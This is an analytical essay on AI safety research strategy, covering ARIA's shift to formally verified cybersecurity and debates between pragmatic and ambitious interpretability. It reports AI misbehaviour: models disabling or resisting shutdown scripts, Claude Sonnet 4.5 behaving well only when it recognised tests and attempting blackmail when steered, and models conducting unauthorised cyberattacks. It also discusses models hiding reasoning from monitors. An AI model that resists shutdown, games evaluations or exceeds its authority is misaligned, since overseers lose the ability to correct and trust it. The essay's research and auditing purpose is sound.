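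The new thesis came in May 2026. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start and succeeded Dalrymple as director, moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, with or without an international agreement on gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the whole change: AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely agreement had become less likely.

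| Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Tools that let experts write models and specifications without being mathematicians | Continues, with more money and a wider scope |
| Provably safe AI could not compete | A learned controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled with the £18 million award |
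| Nobody would use it | An organisation that relies on such a system in production | Moved from physical systems to cybersecurity |

Both forecasts behind the plan had failed, but neither failure is evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA dropped the machine-learning work before anyone could build a provably safe grid controller and compare it with an ordinary one, so the sceptics' economic claim is about as unsettled as it was in 2024.

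### Keeping the modelling language open

The theory survived largely because Dalrymple had never tied it to one kind of system. Engineers have many modelling languages. Differential equations suit quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a power line. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, suits separate events, such as a switch opening. A model of a power grid needs both, while a model of a firewall needs hardly any differential equations.

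Ammann writes that hard-coding any one of these languages would "prematurely cap" what people could use the tools for. The aim is instead a common framework in which experts can define the language their problem needs and combine it with others. The framework should handle systems with infinitely many states, and uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Ammann compares it to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases without anyone having to decide in advance what they would contain.

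The 2024 thesis had already rejected a fixed language before the target changed. It cited Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the outside world is too complex for researchers to build their own picture of it into an AI system. The theorists could therefore continue their work when the application changed from grids to software. ICOT was tied to one language and could not have changed its application so easily.

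The programme still made a bet, at a more abstract level. Ammann expects the common framework to come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. Many kinds of engineering diagrams, from circuits to Petri nets, are also diagrams in this mathematical sense, which is a good reason to hope that one framework can represent them all. But if category theory turns out to be clumsy for large systems, replacing it would be much harder than replacing one modelling language.

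ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that the agency partly hedged this bet. Many of the theory teams work on category theory, but others study probability, logic, or certificates that a system will reach a safe state. Together they are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. That is a sensible product for a theory group, but no one will know whether the languages are any good until engineers write large models in them.

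### HACMS and the move to cybersecurity

When Dalrymple announced the change, the leading candidate for a new demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, and more capable AI gives more people the means to attack them. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview discovered in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, after it had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

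The precedent was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers built flight-control software and proved that key parts of it behaved as specified. One important component was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. If that core is correct, an attacker who takes over one program can't use it to interfere with the rest. Expert attackers then tried to break into real vehicles running the software, including a manned helicopter, and failed. HACMS's leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

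HACMS had a use and a demanding test, and it is strong evidence that proofs can protect real machines, but weaker evidence that they can protect most software, because verification takes so much labour. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann notes that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million-line program would take nearly 3,000 person-years. Engineers who verify code still use the method mainly for small, critical parts.

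ARIA is betting that AI will remove most of this cost. In a 2025 trial on more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced code with a valid proof for 82 percent of tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. Each task was far smaller than an operating system. But in early 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on nearly every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

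Dickson's objection is also easier to answer in cybersecurity. A program runs on a machine that people designed, so a mathematical model can describe its behaviour far more completely than any model describes the weather. ARIA limits the claim to attacks that send data to running code. It leaves out deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as the timing differences that defeated TLS. It estimates that the attacks the claim covers account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime.

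Even here the world model is incomplete. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of prose, and two chips built from the same description can behave differently. A proof that a program is correct on an idealised processor may therefore not apply to any product on sale, as happened with Lindell's proof about Bluetooth.

The specification problem also remains. A proof that a firewall forwards only messages on an approved list does not help if the list is wrong. Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still very hard. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that better AI will not necessarily overcome their inertia.

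ARIA's main safeguard is an independent team of attackers. Each project runs in eight-week cycles. Engineers spend six weeks building and proving a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and in the last week the engineers study the results and choose their next target with ARIA. A project that started on schedule in September 2026 and ran until the end of November 2027 could complete eight cycles.

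If an attack succeeds against a component with a valid proof, the engineers can look for the part that failed, as cryptographers do. But here ARIA pays for the attacks in advance and gives the attackers full access to the engineers' work.

The agency expected to fund three to six engineering teams from a £20 million budget that also had to pay for the attackers. It has since announced eight projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites further proposals on a rolling basis, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the award as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

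### Whether the original target was a mistake

Critics of targets can fairly say that this one was outdated in less than two years. The first thesis appeared in February 2024, and ARIA had abandoned the machine-learning work by autumn 2025. A plan that allowed up to 15 years for research was highly vulnerable to faster progress in AI, the risk that designers of safeguards for future AI should worry about most. Theorists with no deployment vision would not have had an award like the one that was cancelled.

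But the mistake cost little, because ARIA had released funds in stages and stopped before committing the £18 million. Dalrymple had written down what each part of the programme was for, so it was fairly clear which part had lost its purpose. Faster AI progress undermined the case for paying one organisation to improve AI's ability to write models and proofs, but strengthened the case for tools that could use that ability. If the thesis had described the aim only as "mathematics for safe AI", ARIA would have found it much harder to act on the news of faster progress.

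That news, however, came from new models and METR's measurements, not from the written target. ARIA's own question about off-the-shelf tools showed why it mattered. Dalrymple also admits that stopping had not seemed possible until a colleague suggested it. A funder with an equally clear target but nobody willing to give it up might have made the award anyway, much as MITI kept paying for ICOT's special hardware.

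The opposite danger is that teams who can choose a new target every eight weeks can always avoid the one they were about to miss. The attackers' reports are some protection, because each component either withstands the attack or does not. Adoption is a better test over the long run, and ARIA calls it the programme's "ultimate test of success". ARIA would also help by publishing the targets that teams abandoned, with their reasons.

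The argument that ended the machine-learning award could also apply to the toolkit that replaced it. If general-purpose models can soon verify large programs with existing tools, a new toolkit may add little. ARIA answers that its tools and the models complement each other, because AI companies can train models on tasks from the toolkit and more capable models make the toolkit more useful. Complementing the models is better than competing with them, but the toolkit, like ICOT's machines, needs to be compared regularly with the best ordinary alternative.

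Ammann has asked whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. If it does, a grid controller would be a good candidate. Many of the models and tools it needs should exist by then, and building it would finally let someone compare a provably safe controller with an ordinary one.

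## Interpretability research: from full explanation to measurable tasks

ARIA lets its engineers choose a new target every eight weeks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is worth pursuing. Interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers, is mostly experimental, but its researchers face much the same choice as alignment theorists. They can also check their ideas on systems that already exist.

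The field's most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a network completely, as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up this aim because they had seen too little progress towards it, in their own work or anyone else's. They now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure progress with tasks on today's models. They didn't ask everyone to follow, but they thought one more researcher would probably do more good by working this way.

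### What better sparse autoencoders failed to teach

When a model processes an input, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores its concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

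A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this. It rewrites a long list of activations as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. They judged autoencoders by how few entries they used and how closely the sum matched the original activations. They could measure the match by putting the reconstruction back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicted text.

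The resulting scores were hard to interpret. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 10.0 when a layer's activations are deleted, and is 2.4 when the reconstruction replaces them. The reconstruction has recovered 95 percent of the difference, a high score. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

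The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with better scores, but it still could not tell how small the error had to be or what an autoencoder that reached that level could be used for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, admitted he had learned little in the first half of that year. A method could score well on this measure without being useful, which was also the flaw in ICOT's speed target.

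The team learned more once it tested what autoencoders could do. It had predicted that a classifier built from dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

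### A distant goal, a proxy task and a two-week check

Nanda and colleagues now start most projects with a long-range goal, which they call a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone is testing them. The models that matter most for this goal don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the goal. If success on the task wouldn't convince them that they had made progress, they look for another one.

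They then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. In one study, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority, though its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't have to look inside the network. In later tests by another group, some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

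For projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task, the team recommends choosing a setting where useful discoveries seem likely and exploring it freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. The researchers should then find an objective check on what they have learned, preferably with help from someone outside the project. It is enough to predict how a particular change to the model will alter its behaviour. If they can't find a check, they may extend the exploration once, again for a fixed time, and should then move on.

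The method therefore has a use, a test and a deadline, but the use is broad and the researchers can replace the test. The task doesn't have to be narrow either. In one exercise, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. That comes close to testing whether they understood the model, although the training data they could access contained some obvious clues.

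### From 0 to 8 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misbehaviour rate of 0 percent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. The method works roughly like this:

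1. Give the model one prompt that suggests a test and a similar one that suggests a real user.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. If three neurons read 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 for the test and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the user, the difference is 0.7, 0 and 0.1.
3. Run the alignment tests again, subtracting a multiple of this difference from the activations each time.

The model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. The best steering vector, which is a list of differences of this kind, came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though many people had hoped they would make this kind of steering easier.

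The result is good evidence that the 0 percent was unreliable, but weaker evidence that 8 percent is the right figure. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubt this happened. In Lindsey's own account of the work, which they include, several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail, one of the misbehaviours under study. A team that chose its vector only by whether the model stopped mentioning tests might have used one of these and concluded that nothing was wrong.

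### Lindsey's use of tasks as a final check

The audit began with a question rather than a proxy task. According to Lindsey, someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey's team of five usually picks an interesting question and tries many things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey values objective tasks as a final check, but finds them of little help during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

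Another of the team's projects started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activations that seemed to represent this character. They needed this pattern before they could ask whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found anything.

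Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to see inside each new Anthropic model, where there is probably something interesting to find. They expect most researchers to need tighter limits. This is reasonable, but it means their clearest success came from people who don't work the way they recommend. They say their confidence comes from many projects and doesn't depend on this one.

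### Goodhart's Law

Under Goodhart's Law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target. Nanda and colleagues apply this to lie detectors. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and before 95 of them the model writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. A program that searches for such admissions will catch 95 percent of the lies in the benchmark, but none from a model that lies strategically and never writes down its intention.

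The tests that Sonnet 4.5 passed failed in a similar way, since they worked only until a model learned to recognise them. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to regularly attack their own proxy tasks, try them on different data, and replace any that no longer track the long-range goal. But a high score looks the same whether or not the task still tracks the goal, and the researchers who earned it have little reason to doubt it, so ARIA's use of independent attackers is a stronger safeguard.

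Anthropic ran into the problem again in 2026. After its models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks on real systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added direct tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should help catch a repeat of the same failure, but they are less likely to catch a different one, and they will become less informative if developers keep adjusting models until they pass.

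### Ngo on breakthroughs that nobody planned

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to its whole style of reasoning. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years, roughly the DeepMind team's horizon, they might never have started.

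Nanda and colleagues concede that short exploration periods may prevent some breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to do open-ended work. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. In their view, the hard part is recognising which ideas are worth persisting with.

Ngo's examples are a better argument against requiring research to have a foreseeable use than against requiring it to be tested. Newton could not foresee satellites, but he could test his theory against planetary records. The DeepMind team similarly accepts that someone who only wants to understand networks may not need a North Star, but insists that they still need objective checks. Newton's and Darwin's theories, like the inventions in TRACES, were also chosen after they had succeeded.

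In the discussion that followed, Ngo distinguished between work that mainly influences politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models safer, and science that could explain something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim for engineering but drift into producing evidence for politicians. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Shah thought that engineering such as monitoring models' reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would. Ngo considered that "getting lucky", whereas people would know in advance if a scientific approach had worked.

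Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put that goal aside when it began scaling up neural networks.

### A numerical illustration of the two-week limit

In this example with invented figures, a researcher has 44 weeks. Each small idea takes two weeks and has a one in five chance of being worth 1 point. One big idea takes all 44 weeks, shows no sign of success until the end, and has a one in fifty chance of being worth 500 points.

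| Plan | Calculation | Average value | Chance of any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try 22 small ideas | 22 × 0.2 × 1 | 4.4 | 99% |
| Work on the big idea to the end | 0.02 × 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Drop the big idea after two weeks, then try 21 small ones | 21 × 0.2 × 1 | 4.2 | 99% |

A researcher who starts the big idea under a strict two-week limit always ends up following the last plan, which has the lowest average. Seeing the big idea through has the highest average, but it produces nothing 98 times in 100. If success is worth less than 220 points, its average falls below 4.4 (0.02 × 220) and it is no longer the best plan. Nobody knows these numbers when a project begins, and people who love an idea tend to guess too high.

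A whole field can spread the risk. If 50 researchers all try small ideas, they produce 220 points on average. If five of them each work on a different big idea instead, the average rises to

45 × 4.4 + 5 × 10 = 248.

There is only about a 10 percent chance that any of the five succeeds, so in most ten-month periods trying would make the field look worse.

The answer changes if big ideas give early signs. Suppose that many big ideas are available, and that after two weeks half of the good ones show some partial progress, but so do a tenth of the bad ones. A researcher who continues only when there is a sign will continue with about 11 percent of the ideas. The average time per idea is then about 6.5 weeks, and one idea in 100 ends in success. Over many such periods, the average value of 44 weeks' work is

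(44 / 6.5) × 0.01 × 500 ≈ 34,

more than three times the return from finishing every big idea.

A two-week check can therefore help even with very long projects, if partial progress is enough to continue. Nanda and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. Their main advice allows only one extension without a proxy task, but in their reply to critics they describe the limit as a time to check in, and people with new ideas or signs of progress may continue. The lenient version is much better for theory, where partial progress might be a proof for a simple case, like ARC's results on random networks. But if a theory has no informative simple cases, a two-week check will mostly reflect how enthusiastic the theorist is.

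### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the picture they build up may be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer look inside and discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

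Gao agrees that a field needs regular feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability can supply its own. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model predicts the name that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen components. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, in new models it trained to be easy to understand. To test such an explanation, the team replaces everything outside it with average values and checks whether the model can still do the task. The team has yet to show that the method can explain existing models.

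According to Gao, every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field uses weaker tests and tries to make them stricter. This clearly measures progress towards full understanding, but it doesn't show what a partial score allows anyone to do, which was the DeepMind team's concern about autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, as they judge everything else.

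One commenter doubted that the aim makes sense, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. If the aim is only to give well-supported answers to particular questions, the commenter argued, it is hard to distinguish from pragmatic work. A supporter answered that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who use a warning signal to correct a model also encourage it to hide the signal. The supporter thought a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

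### New doubts about superposition

In October 2026, the case for ambition received unexpected support from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped discover the original evidence for superposition. After many months of studying neurons, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. For example, the neuron for cats and cars seems to respond to a V shape that both share.

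Cammarata retrained the old image model with ordinary design improvements and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active. One of their findings, highlighted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

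Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because a description of every neuron would not explain what billions of them do together. A neuron's behaviour on ordinary text also does not show what it will do in an untested situation, which is what safety researchers most need to know.

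If Cammarata is right, the field spent about three years building tools to solve a problem that the networks did not have. Proxy tasks gave the DeepMind team good reason to invest less in those tools, but little reason to question the theory behind them. In December 2025 the team still listed superposition among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. A task can show that a method performs worse than a simpler one without showing why, and finding out why may take long, open-ended study, which a strict time limit discourages.

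### Use-inspired research and Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper at the major machine learning conference ICML 2026, tries to combine the two approaches. It recommends use-inspired basic research, in Stokes's sense, because it may produce solutions that keep working in new conditions and have known limits on where they apply. The Sonnet 4.5 audit would be a good place to start. Steering solved an urgent problem there, but someone still needs to explain why several vectors stopped the model from talking about tests without changing how it behaved. Choosing a problem for its use still doesn't settle how long to spend on it, so the argument about time limits remains.

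A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalise. The team changed course partly because AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, and people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

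Lindsey's other main reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The DeepMind researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because its written reasoning contained the explanation. As that becomes less common, they will more often need tools that read a model's activations directly. Some of those tools came from the effort to reverse-engineer models completely, which both teams have now given up.

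Lindsey's horizon is also 18 months, much longer than two weeks. A team could therefore adopt Anthropic's new priorities and still pursue the big idea in the numerical example, which takes ten months, as long as nobody required a finished result at the first check.
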